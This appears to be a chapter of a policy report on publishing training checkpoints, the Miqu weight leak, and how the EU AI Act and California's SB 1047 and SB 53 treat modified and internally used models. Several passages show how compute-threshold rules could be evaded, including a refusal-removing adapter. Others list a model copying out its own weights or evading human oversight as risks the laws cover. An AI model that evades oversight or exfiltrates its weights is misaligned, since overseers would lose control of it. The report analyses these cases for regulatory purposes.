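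All the Pythia models in a given suite were trained on the same data in the same order, and a published tool reconstructs the data used at each step. This let researchers study questions that can't be answered from the final weights alone. For example, Biderman and colleagues repeated the last 7 or 21 per cent of some training runs with most pronouns in the data changed to feminine ones, which reduced gender bias on a test. They also found that a passage's position in the training data made no difference to whether the model memorised it. In models with at least 2.8 billion parameters, accuracy was linked to how often the relevant terms occurred in the data, but only after step 65,000, 45 per cent of the way through training.

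Researchers have since added more training runs with different random starting points. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) uses nine of these per model to check that its findings on ambiguous words hold across runs. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) compares Pythia with GPT-2-style models whose checkpoints are also public. Some of this research takes little compute. The main experiments in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026), which cover dozens of OLMo checkpoints, took about six hours on Apple hardware.

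Pythia's models are now weak, and the largest scores around chance on the MMLU exam. The latest OLMo release, Olmicro, is an attempt to replace them. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* (30 November 2026) describes five base models with 1,707 intermediate checkpoints, and lists resuming training runs among the checkpoints' uses. The smallest model takes about a day to pre-train on eight chips. *Olmicro* (2026), a summary on a Korean PyTorch forum, reports that the release includes the optimizer state. It also reports that the largest model scored 77.3 per cent on MATH-500, a maths test, after post-training, but that Ai2 published only the base models, so users have to do the post-training themselves.

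| Series | Model sizes (parameters) | Intermediate checkpoints | Training compute of the largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia (2023) | 70 million to 12 billion | 154 for each of 16 models | 2 × 10²² FLOP |
| Olmo 3 (2025) | 7 and 32 billion | All those saved, from every stage | 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Olmicro (2026) | 275 million to 2.7 billion | 1,707 across five models | 9 × 10²² FLOP |

The compute figures are estimates from the formula 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Even Olmo 3's figure is only about a ninth of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

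### The miqu leak

EleutherAI and Ai2 chose to publish their checkpoints, but the French company Mistral had an earlier model leaked by a customer's employee. According to *Where does Miqu come from?* (Gao, 2024), an account called "Miqu Dev" uploaded a 70-billion-parameter model named miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face around 28 January 2024. A post on the message board 4chan also spread it. The weights had been quantised, or rounded to fewer bits, which let the model run on cheaper hardware but made it somewhat less accurate.

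Users trying to work out where the file came from noticed its prompt format, the layout in which a model expects its input, and guessed that "mi" stood for Mistral and "qu" for quantised. Second State's *miqu-1-70b* quotes a user whose tests put it just behind Mistral Medium, one of the company's stronger models, on a test of conversation. This led many to suspect that the file was Mistral Medium. They were right that the model was Mistral's, but the clues weren't enough to identify which one it was.

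Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the leak. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* reports that he blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer and called the file a quantised, watermarked version of an old model. Mistral had retrained the model from Meta's Llama 2 so that it could quickly start working with a few customers. The leaked model's pre-training finished on the day Mistral 7B was released, in September 2023.

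Miqu was an early version that Mistral had already moved past, but it wasn't strictly an intermediate checkpoint, because Mistral had finished that round of training and given the result to customers. It still performed well in informal community tests in the first days after the leak. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reports that it equalled or beat Mixtral, Mistral's strongest open model, in most of these tests, and that on one benchmark only GPT-4 did better.

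Others soon built on it. Senku-70B's developer fine-tuned a copy of miqu that someone had converted back from the quantised format, though the conversion couldn't restore the precision lost in rounding. The model's page, *Senku 70B Full GGUF*, claims a score of 84.89 on EQ-Bench, a test of emotional understanding. The developer also offered the changes separately, for people who already had the leaked weights. A watermark may help a company trace a leak, but it didn't prevent people from modifying and sharing this model.

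Mistral had shared the weights privately. A rule triggered by public release would not have covered that transfer. If the rule had applied to anyone, it would have been the leaker.

### Three checkpoints from one run

Suppose Heron's developer publishes a checkpoint 10, 70 or 95 per cent of the way through a training run of 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and another company completes the run. The table is illustrative, and its prices assume that Heron's chips work as efficiently as Olmo 3's did in its main pre-training. That pre-training took about 977,000 GPU-hours, or $1.95 million at the $2 an hour that Ettinger and colleagues use.

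| Share of training completed | 10% | 70% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute already in the checkpoint (FLOP) | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 8.4 × 10²⁴ | 1.14 × 10²⁵ |
| Compute still needed (FLOP) | 1.08 × 10²⁵ | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | 6 × 10²³ |
| Cost of finishing pre-training | $20 million | $6.7 million | $1.1 million |
| Is the checkpoint above 10²⁵? | No | No | Yes |
| Is the second company's own run above 10²⁵? | Yes | No | No |
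| Is the finished model above 10²⁵ if both runs count? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If a regulator counts each company's compute separately, neither company reaches the threshold in the case of the 70 per cent checkpoint, although the finished model is above it. The same is true of any Heron checkpoint from about 17 to 83 per cent of the way through training. In general, for a run of total compute C and a threshold T, both companies stay below the threshold if the share completed at the checkpoint lies between 1 − T/C and T/C. If C is more than twice T, at least one of the two companies must use more than T, but a third company could take over partway and split the work again.

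Adding up all the compute solves this problem if everyone completes the original run. But the recipient of the 70 per cent checkpoint could stop ordinary pre-training, lower the learning rate and train on 400 billion tokens of selected data. This would use about 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP and cost about $440,000. The total would be 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the threshold under any counting method.

Such a model would have seen less data than Heron and might be noticeably weaker, but the OLMo 2 scores suggest that the loss could be modest. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model scored 4.74 on the how-to test after 10 per cent of pre-training, 8.39 after 60 per cent and 8.84 after 80 per cent, all far below its score after midtraining. *How2Everything* doesn't report midtraining from an earlier checkpoint, though, so a modest loss is only a guess.

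### Should release rules cover checkpoints?

Published checkpoints have clear research value. Ai2 credits its open releases with helping outsiders find unintended behaviour, gaps in medical knowledge and the sources of models' reasoning abilities. It also makes an economic argument. Its *OMAI compute now live* cites an internal estimate that exploratory work can take up 82 per cent of a training effort, and other laboratories may have to repeat that work if it stays private. Ai2 has an interest in this argument, but the Pythia studies support the claim that checkpoints are useful for research, since nobody could have done those studies with final weights alone.

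None of this work provides measured evidence of harm from a published intermediate checkpoint. The studies of Pythia and OLMo measure how models learn, and the model cards contain warnings but no reports of incidents. Ai2's card for Olmo Hybrid warns that users can easily prompt it to produce harmful content, as with any base model that lacks safety filtering. *Experimental Checkpoints* is a page for Olmo 3 7B checkpoints with no safety training. Its terms forbid using them in public products and require people who request access to accept all liability, but such terms restrain only people who intend to follow them.

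When the finished weights are already public, an earlier checkpoint probably adds little risk, because someone with bad intentions would normally use the finished model, which is better. An exception would be a checkpoint that lacks a safeguard the developer added late in training. The case for covering checkpoints is much stronger when a company keeps a powerful model closed but releases or loses control of a late checkpoint. A rule that covered only checkpoints of runs above 10²⁵ FLOP would exempt Pythia, Olmo 3 and Olmicro.

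Such a rule would cover Heron's 70 per cent checkpoint only if it counted the compute planned for the whole run. Developers usually plan the length of a run in advance, because many learning-rate schedules depend on it, but the plan can change. Ettinger and colleagues stretched the schedule for the smaller Olmo 3 model from 5 trillion tokens to 5.93 trillion, and stopped the larger one at 5.5 trillion instead of 5.93 trillion. A developer close to the threshold could in good faith publish a checkpoint from a run planned to stay below it, then later decide to keep training.

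## The EU AI Act: when a model is on the market and who answers for a modified one

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, partly addresses training runs that grow larger than planned. Developers have to estimate a model's training compute before the main run starts and keep tracking it afterwards. The Act also has rules on when a model counts as released and who is responsible for it after another company modifies it. The release rules cover many unusual cases, but the rules on modified models leave more gaps.

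The Act regulates AI systems and general-purpose AI models separately. Duties for systems depend mostly on what the system is for, so a system that sorts job applications faces stricter rules than one that recommends films. Duties for models apply to the company that supplies the model, whatever its customers build with it. Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, confirms that a model on its own isn't a system. A company that sells a chatbot built on its own model can therefore have both sets of duties.

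### Placing a model on the market

A company takes on the duties of a model's "provider" when it places the model on the market. Placing a model on the market means supplying it in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. If a company hires another firm to train a model and then markets it under its own name, the hiring company is the provider.

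The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 explain how it will apply these rules. They aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The guidelines list downloads, APIs, cloud services, phone apps and physical copies as ways of placing a model on the market.

The list also includes copying a model onto a customer's own infrastructure, so the release doesn't have to be public. Under these rules, Mistral's retrained version of Llama 2 would probably have been on the market as soon as early-access customers received the weights, before anyone leaked them. (The leak came well before the duties for models began, on 2 August 2025.)

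The provider can be anywhere in the world. A developer outside the EU can avoid the duties by clearly excluding distribution and use of its model in the EU. If another company then builds the model into a product and sells it there, that company becomes the model's provider. If Heron's developer excluded the EU and a start-up sold French schools a tutoring app built on Heron, the start-up would have to assess the risks of a very large model that it didn't train and may know little about.

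### Research, prototypes and internal use

Article 3(63), which defines general-purpose models, leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Article 2(8) similarly exempts research, testing and development activity on systems and models before they reach the market or enter service, except for testing in real-world conditions. Neither exception continues after release, so a company that has put a file up for download as part of its business can't keep the exception by calling the file "experimental".

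The duties also apply to a developer that keeps its model inside its own product. Under recital 97, a model counts as being on the market when its provider builds it into a system and offers that system, even if no outsider can obtain the model separately.

The recital makes an exception for a company that uses its own model purely for internal processes, provided these aren't essential for providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. Under the guidelines, a model used internally counts as placed on the market if either condition isn't met. If Heron's developer used an unreleased Heron to screen job applicants in the EU, the model would count as on the market because the screening affects the applicants' rights. Using it only to summarise staff meetings probably wouldn't place it on the market.

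Software development is harder to classify. If Heron wrote and maintained the code for its developer's paid chatbot, the developer could argue that its engineers could have done the work without Heron, only more slowly. Neither the recital nor the guidelines explain how much a service must depend on a model before the model's work is "essential". The recital adds that the most powerful models, those with systemic risk, should always be subject to the relevant duties. This could mean that the internal exception never applies to these models, but a recital can only help interpret the articles, not override them.

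### Two compute thresholds

The Act defines a general-purpose model by its generality and its ability to do many different tasks competently. These qualities are hard to check, so the guidelines use a rough indicator. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Training a model with a billion parameters on a large dataset takes about that much compute.

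A model can meet the indicator without being general-purpose, for example if it was trained with 10²⁴ FLOP but can only transcribe speech. A smaller model that doesn't meet the indicator could still qualify if it is unusually versatile.

The Commission raised the figure after consulting on a draft. Several of its original examples were models below 10²³ FLOP that academic groups and non-profits had trained purely for research, and the Commission decided that these didn't represent the models the Act should cover. The largest Pythia and Olmicro models are below the final figure. The larger Olmo 3 model is well above it, although Ai2 might argue that, as a non-profit giving away research models, it isn't engaged in commercial activity.

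The Act presumes that a model above the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold for systemic risk has "high-impact capabilities", which would put it among the most advanced models. A provider can dispute this with evidence such as benchmark results, but not by arguing that its safeguards make the model safe enough to exempt. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from the Act's scientific panel.

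### Which duties begin before release

According to the guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins at the start of its large pre-training run, and all later work by the same provider counts as part of the same model. Heron's checkpoints, base model and finished assistant would therefore be one model at different stages. The table shows when the main duties begin for a model that its developer intends to release.

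| Duty | Models covered | When it begins |
|---|---|---|
| Notify the Commission | Systemic risk | Within two weeks of reaching 10²⁵ FLOP or learning that the model will reach it |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks | Systemic risk | At the start of pre-training, and then continuously |
| Protect the weights and the hardware | Systemic risk | At the start of pre-training |
| Follow a policy on EU copyright law | All general-purpose | At the start of pre-training |
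| Publish a summary of the training data | All general-purpose | When the model goes on the market |
| Provide technical documentation | All general-purpose, with an exemption for some open models | When the model goes on the market |

Heron's developer plans to use 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so it would have to notify the Commission around the time it finalised that plan, possibly before pre-training had begun. A developer that planned a run of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and then extended it would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the run would cross the threshold. But if it had already published a checkpoint, the notice would come too late to affect copies already downloaded.

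Providers of models with systemic risk must also report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. Serious incidents under the guidelines include the theft of a model's weights and a model copying its own weights out of the company. Mistral probably wouldn't have had to report the miqu leak under this rule, since a 70-billion-parameter model based on Llama 2 was most likely trained with far less than 10²⁵ FLOP.

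Some duties begin with pre-training, which is in some tension with the law's exemption for research and development before release. The most natural reading is that these early duties apply to companies that intend to put the model on the market. A company that trained a model above the threshold purely for its own research could argue that it isn't a provider, because the definition of a provider requires placing a model on the market. The guidelines don't discuss this case directly.

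Much of the detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that companies can sign to show they comply. Its safety chapter commits signatories to evaluating a model at chosen points during development, and to sending the AI Office a report on the model's risks before it goes on the market. The Code's evaluations can therefore apply to an unreleased model, but the deadline for the report depends on when the model is released. Companies that don't sign must show compliance another way and, according to the guidelines, should expect more requests for information.

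### The one-third rule

Other rules apply when a different company modifies the model. Recital 97 accepts that fine-tuning can turn one model into a new one, but the Act doesn't settle who is then responsible, as Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out. The Commission's answer is that the modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicator of such a change, it uses

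compute for the modification > ⅓ × compute for the original model

If the modifier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the guidelines set the modifier's limit at a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other general-purpose model.

The Commission chose a proportion because training on the same data takes more compute for a bigger model, so a fixed limit would be stricter for people who modify big models. This is reasonable, but it makes the allowance for the largest models very large. A company could use almost 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to modify Heron without becoming a provider, which is more than DeepSeek used to pre-train V3-Base.

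Suppose DeepSeek had released only V3-Base, and another firm had turned it into R1. The post-training took at most about 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP, or 5 per cent of V3-Base's compute. That is below the one-third threshold of about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so by this measure the firm would not be a provider.

The share could be even lower. For models without systemic risk, the guidelines count only compute that directly updates the model's own weights. R1-Zero was a separate model whose answers helped train R1, so the firm could arguably leave out the compute used to train it. If the firm also left out the compute used to create example answers, 41,000 GPU-hours would remain, about 1.5 per cent of what the base model took.

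The result changes if the firm can't estimate V3-Base's compute, for example because DeepSeek has kept the amount of training data secret. The limit would then be a third of 10²³, or 3.3 × 10²² FLOP. Even the smaller estimate for R1, roughly 5 × 10²² FLOP, is above that. The firm's legal position for the same work would therefore depend on how much DeepSeek had disclosed.

R1 also shows how poorly compute can measure the size of a change. It solved about five times as many AIME problems as its base model, which looks like a significant change in capability. The Commission could still treat the firm as a provider, because the guidelines describe the one-third figure as indicative and require a case-by-case assessment. But the Commission says in its published answers to common questions that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they exceed one third.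 A firm at 5 per cent could reasonably rely on that answer.

DeepSeek itself developed R1 from its earlier model V3. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that further development by the original provider never creates a new model, however much compute it takes. V3 and R1 would therefore be stages of one model, and DeepSeek's duties would cover both. DeepSeek has until 2 August 2027 to comply because it released them before the rules began to apply. According to Clifford Chance (2025), a third party that now makes significant changes to such a model doesn't appear to get this extra time.

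The outside firm would have avoided only fairly light duties. A modifier who becomes a provider has to document only the modification, and its copyright policy and data summary cover only the data it added. Neither DeepSeek nor the firm would automatically have had to test R1 for dangerous abilities, because R1's total compute is below the systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ operations. CERRE (2025), a Brussels research centre on regulation, says that providers of models without systemic risk also have no comparable duties to monitor a model after release or report serious incidents. For R1, then, the systemic-risk threshold affects a provider's duties more than the one-third rule does.

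Cursor says it used about three times as much compute on Composer 2 as went into the base model, which is nine times the limit. If that is correct, Cursor would be the provider of the modified model in the EU, responsible for documenting its own training.

### Testing the rule on other releases

A company that uploads only Heron's base model as part of its business has to meet all the duties for systemic risk. If another company then finishes training the model, using the same ratio of finishing compute to base compute as DeepSeek, it adds only about 5 per cent to the compute, which is too little to make it a provider.

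Heron's original developer is then the only company with a duty to assess the model's systemic risks. The guidelines imply that the developer should anticipate changes of this size, since they justify the one-third rule partly on the grounds that an original provider can't reasonably foresee the effects of larger ones. One way to do this is hostile fine-tuning before release, which OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The company that finishes Heron may know much more about the resulting assistant, but it has no duty as a model provider to test it.

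**A checkpoint.** Suppose Heron's developer stops training early and publishes the latest checkpoint, and another company completes the run. If s is the share of the run already done, the second company becomes a provider when

(1 − s) / s > ⅓, which means s < ¾.

A company that builds on existing weights has to include the compute used to train those weights in the new model's total. This makes the EU rule much harder to avoid than one that counts each company's compute separately.

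| Share of Heron's run done at publication | 10% | 70% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute in the checkpoint (FLOP) | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 8.4 × 10²⁴ | 9.6 × 10²⁴ | 1.14 × 10²⁵ |
| Second company's compute, relative to the checkpoint | 900% | 43% | 25% | 5% |
| Provider of a model above 10²⁵ FLOP | Second company | Second company | Neither, by these indicators | Original developer |

The gap for Heron is between 75 and about 83 per cent of the run, compared with 17 to 83 per cent under separate counting. The Commission would also know about the project if the developer had planned the full run and given notice. But the rule doesn't cover the lower-compute approach from the previous section, in which the second company takes the 70 per cent checkpoint and trains it briefly on selected data. That adds only about 3 per cent, so the total stays below 10²⁵ FLOP.

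Training an adapter, an add-on file, on a billion tokens would take at most about 0.005 per cent of the compute used to train Heron. The adapter's author therefore wouldn't become a provider under the one-third rule, even if its only purpose is to remove Heron's refusals. Sun and colleagues would classify the adapter as part of the model, because it consists of trained parameters and doesn't work on its own. That is technically sensible, but it doesn't change the author's status under the rule. If the author trained the adapter through Heron's API, the original developer might count as the one who made the change, since the guidelines treat control over the weights as an important factor.

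Suppose a company averages the weights of two models that different developers fine-tuned from the same base. Training the base took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and each fine-tuning took 10²⁴. The averaging takes only a few operations per weight, far less than a third of the compute used for the base or for either fine-tuning.

But the guidelines require a merged model's cumulative compute to include the training of the weights that went into it. Counting the shared base once gives 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Counting it once for each model gives 1.4 × 10²⁵, which is above the systemic-risk threshold. The guidelines don't specify which total to use, or whether the second model's training counts as part of the merging company's modification. Depending on the answers, the company could be the provider of a model with systemic risk or have no model-level duties at all.

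Several companies modifying a model in turn can push its total compute past 10²⁵ FLOP, even if each adds no more than one third of the original model's compute. Suppose the base model took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and each company adds 30 per cent to the version it receives. The total is 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP after the first company and about 1.01 × 10²⁵ after the second. If "original model" means the first one in the chain, each company can add up to 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and crossing 10²⁵ still takes only two or three of them. The guidelines have no rule for adding up the compute used by unconnected companies.

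Companies that planned such a chain together would be taking a risk, because the Commission could call it a joint project. When several organisations develop a model for a consortium, the guidelines usually treat the coordinator as the provider. Independent companies that built on each other's work would be much harder to hold responsible. The Commission's best argument against them would probably be that the last modification changed the model significantly, whatever its share of the compute.

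### What the open-source exemption covers

The Act exempts providers of some open models from keeping technical documentation for the authorities, preparing documentation for companies that build on the model, and, if they are based outside the EU, appointing a representative there. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, because publishing the weights reveals little about that data.

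The guidelines interpret the conditions strictly:

- The licence has to let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model. A research-only licence doesn't qualify, nor does one that requires a separate agreement above a certain number of users. The provider can ask for attribution, and can restrict dangerous uses if the restrictions are proportionate and don't unfairly target particular groups.
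- The provider can't make money from access to the model. Offering it only on a website that charges users or shows them advertisements counts as making money, and so in most cases does requiring personal data. Optional paid support is allowed.
- The weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model all have to be public. The last of these includes at least the model's capabilities, its limitations and the kinds of input and output it handles.

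Some cautious releases could fail these conditions. For example, the experimental Olmo 3 checkpoints have terms that forbid using them in public products. If Ai2 counted as a commercial supplier, it would have to argue that this ban was a proportionate safety restriction and not simply a research-only licence.

The exemption is meant to reflect that open models help research and are already transparent. The claim about transparency is doubtful in practice, because many model cards contain little information. A provider that publishes weights with an almost empty page may not qualify for the exemption, because it hasn't published the required information on usage.

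The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk, so Heron's developer would owe every duty even if it gave the weights away under the most permissive licence. This makes sense, since anyone can remove the safeguards from open weights. But the Commission's powers are poorly suited to open weights, because it can require a provider to recall a model, but a recall doesn't remove the copies that people already have.

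### Are some modified models left unregulated?

According to Sun and colleagues, Holtman and Chin raised the concern in 2025 that the Commission's guidelines never clearly define what a model is, so companies can't always tell when they have modified one or who its provider is. This leaves it unclear whether some modified models are regulated at all. In a related paper that year, Holtman and Chin proposed that the provider of a new model should state in its documentation exactly what it considers part of the model.

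Such statements would help with some disputes, like whether a content filter sold with a model is part of it. They wouldn't help much with the cases above, because even if everyone agrees that an adapter is part of a model, its author still has no duties as a provider.

The European Commission says it spares most modifiers to protect innovation, so that the great majority of developers can build on existing models without an excessive burden. Its guidelines add that few modifications may reach the one-third compute threshold today, but that the number could rise as companies spend more compute on them.

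This argument is a good one for people who adapt a small model to answer questions about tax forms, because nobody would gain much from millions of extra documents and the AI Office couldn't read them. The omission of small modifiers is therefore clearly deliberate. The uncertainty about mergers and chains looks more like an oversight, since the guidelines mention merged weights but never explain who answers for a merged model.

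The argument is weaker for changes that take little compute but have large effects, such as removing a model's refusals. Sun and colleagues point out that a much longer training run may change a model's behaviour less. A rule based on compute would therefore cover some developers who make harmless changes and exempt some who make dangerous ones.

In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg propose combining a compute threshold with an assessment of whether the change creates or increases risks. According to Sun and colleagues, Hacker and Holweg would class jailbreaking and reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback as substantial modifications, and minor fine-tuning as insubstantial. This would handle a refusal-removing adapter better than the one-third rule does. But people would then disagree about what is substantial, as Sun and colleagues also note. A hobbyist can estimate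 FLOP with a formula, but would struggle to predict every risk.

The Act already uses a test of this kind for systems. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes how a company that makes a system high-risk by changing its purpose takes over as its provider, and the original provider has to cooperate. Someone who turned a general chatbot into a tool for sorting job applicants could acquire heavy duties without training anything. But the test depends on the system's use, so it doesn't cover a modified model that somebody only posts for download.

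Another option is to give the original developer more responsibility. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) considers requiring developers to monitor large modifications and refuse access to customers who have broken the rules before. A company could do this for fine-tuning through its API, but not for weights that people have already downloaded, where the EU's gap matters most.

Modifiers who have no duties under these rules may still be liable for harm. Hacker and Holweg argue that a company that substantially modifies a model becomes its manufacturer under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, and may have to pay for harm caused by defects. This gives commercial modifiers a reason to test their models, but it probably does little to deter an anonymous uploader.

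### Early responses and enforcement

*Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) provides some evidence on how developers have responded to the Act. It covers about 4.2 million repository cards, a million discussions and more than 70 million commit messages (notes that accompany changes to files) from public model, dataset and application repositories created on Hugging Face up to 2 September 2026. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues searched these for the Act's name, its number and the abbreviation "AIA".

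Two people independently classified every match and resolved their disagreements. Many of the matches were false, mostly because "AIA" is also the code for the Arosi language. Removing these left 1,394 cards (only 0.033 per cent of all cards), 41 discussions and 132 commit messages that mentioned the Act.

Of the 1,012 model cards that did, 955 contained statements about compliance or responsibility. These were often a sentence or two in which the owner claimed to comply or made users responsible for complying, with little explanation of how. Users alleged violations in fifteen of the discussions, but one user had started ten of those discussions, and others reported some of that user's posts as spam.

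Nine cards claimed that the Act, or part of it, didn't apply. One owner argued that the model wasn't general-purpose because it was below the Act's threshold of 10²³ FLOP. That figure comes from the Commission's guidelines, not the Act, and a model below it can still be general-purpose. People may treat the figure as a firm legal limit because it is much simpler to apply than the Act's own definition.

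Mojica-Hanke and colleagues see a large gap in documented compliance and call for Hugging Face to provide templates and automatic checks. Templates would probably help, but the 0.033 per cent figure is weak evidence that people are breaking the law. Most cards on the site describe datasets, applications, small models or light modifications of other people's models, and the cards' owners often have no duties as model providers. The search also missed anyone who complied without naming the Act. A better measure would be the share of models above 10²³ FLOP whose providers have published a training-data summary.

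The study includes one clear example of the Act affecting a release. The owners of Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, two open image generators, announced that they had deprecated both models, partly to prepare for the Act's requirements in 2026.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models released before August 2025, including V3-Base and R1, have until August 2027 to comply. Amendments in 2026 postponed many of the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028. The Commission has promised to revise its guidelines as it gains experience, but in November 2026 Mojica-Hanke and colleagues still cited them as the source of the 10²³ figure.

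## California, New York and Illinois: from derivative models to internal use

A year before the European Commission published its guidelines, California nearly took a different approach to modified models. In 2024 the legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that would have made the developer of a very large model responsible for most versions that other people made from it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. SB 53, which California adopted a year later, has no category for derivative models. It mostly requires developers to disclose how they manage risks, including risks from models they haven't released. New York and Illinois have since copied most of it.

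### SB 1047 and its derivatives clause

The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024, text from AGORA) defined a "covered" model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing.

Under SB 1047, anyone who fine-tuned a covered model would become the developer of a new covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. The original developer would remain responsible for smaller modifications, according to the blogger thezvi's *Guide to SB 1047*. Both thresholds were fixed, unlike the EU's one-third rule.

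The bill called the smaller modifications "covered model derivatives". The term also included unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, and copies changed without fine-tuning, for example by giving the model new tools.

Read literally, the clause counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. At the chip prices used earlier for Heron, that buys about 5.4 × 10²⁴ operations. Removing a model's refusals takes far fewer, and a copy altered that way would have been neither a covered model nor a derivative. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) describes an earlier version with no minimum cost in this clause, so the drafters probably added the figure without noticing this effect. A court might still have read the clause according to the bill's evident purpose, as thezvi did.

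SB 1047 required a developer to write a safety protocol before training began, including how it would test for dangers from derivatives and later modifications. Before releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure. It also had to take reasonable care to prevent such harm from the model and its derivatives, and it couldn't release the model if an unreasonable risk remained. The same rules applied to a developer that used its own model for anything beyond training, evaluation or legal compliance, so the bill already covered internal use.

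Before publishing weights, a company would have had to assess what others might turn them into. It would also have had to take reasonable care that people could reliably attribute a derivative's actions to that derivative. Because open-weight developers can't monitor or recall other people's copies, they would have found the same standard harder to meet than closed developers would, and some might have decided it was safer not to publish.

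The open-source community also worried about a requirement that developers be able to shut their models down. In June 2024 the committee replied that this applied only to models a developer controlled, and that downloaded models wouldn't contain "an immutable kill switch". The wording at the time was less clear, because it included that limit for derivatives but not for covered models themselves. The final text applied the limit to both. It also replaced a demand for "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty of "reasonable care".

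There was still a good argument for the clause. After cases like DeepSeek's R1, somebody needs to test what later training could do to a model, and the original developer is usually best able to do it.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, according to CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024). In his veto message, quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), he objected that the bill covered only the most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it did not take into account whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. Open-weight developers, by contrast, thought the bill made them responsible for too much.

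### Five definitions in SB 53

SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. It doesn't prohibit any release. Its scope depends mainly on five definitions, all in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025).

A "foundation model" is trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A base model qualifies, as a finished assistant does, because the definition doesn't require a model to follow instructions. The developer of a model built only to write code could perhaps argue that the model doesn't qualify.

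A "frontier model" is a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes operations from the original training run and from any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". A company therefore can't stay below the threshold by treating its post-training as a separate project.

A "frontier developer" is a person or company that has trained, or started to train, a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. Because intended use counts, the law covers a developer from the start of a large training run, long before it has anything to publish.

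A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. An earlier draft set the threshold at $100 million.

To "deploy" a frontier model is to make it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Uploading base weights and giving a customer a private copy both qualify. The definition excludes sharing a model primarily to develop or evaluate it, so a company can send an unreleased model to outside safety testers or contractors without first publishing a report.

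The exception may also cover a developer privately giving its base model to another company to finish, since the developer could argue that the purpose was development. That argument would be much weaker for a public upload, because people can download the file for any reason.

### Which duties apply before release

| Duty under SB 53 | Who has it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a transparency report with the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions | All frontier developers | Before or at deployment |
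| Add summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and of outside evaluators' involvement | Large frontier developers | Before or at deployment |
| Write, publish and follow a safety framework | Large frontier developers | With or without a release |
| Send the state summaries of any assessments of risk from internal use | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses |
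| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery |
| Protect whistleblowers | All frontier developers | With or without a release |

Only the requirements in the top two rows depend on deploying a model or a substantially modified version of one. The framework applies well before deployment. It must explain how a large developer reviews risks before deciding to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally", and how the developer protects unreleased weights from theft and tampering by employees or outsiders. It must also explain how the developer manages catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

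The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with certain weapons, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The definition covers a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, so even unused weights stored on a company's servers can pose a catastrophic risk.

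The committee covered internal use because transparency reports describe only released models, while the most serious risks may appear well before release. An earlier version of the bill would have made assessments of internal use public. Under the enacted version, companies send confidential summaries to the Office of Emergency Services, the state agency that handles disasters. Confidentiality makes it easier for companies to be frank, but outside researchers can't compare what a company tells the state with what it promises in its framework.

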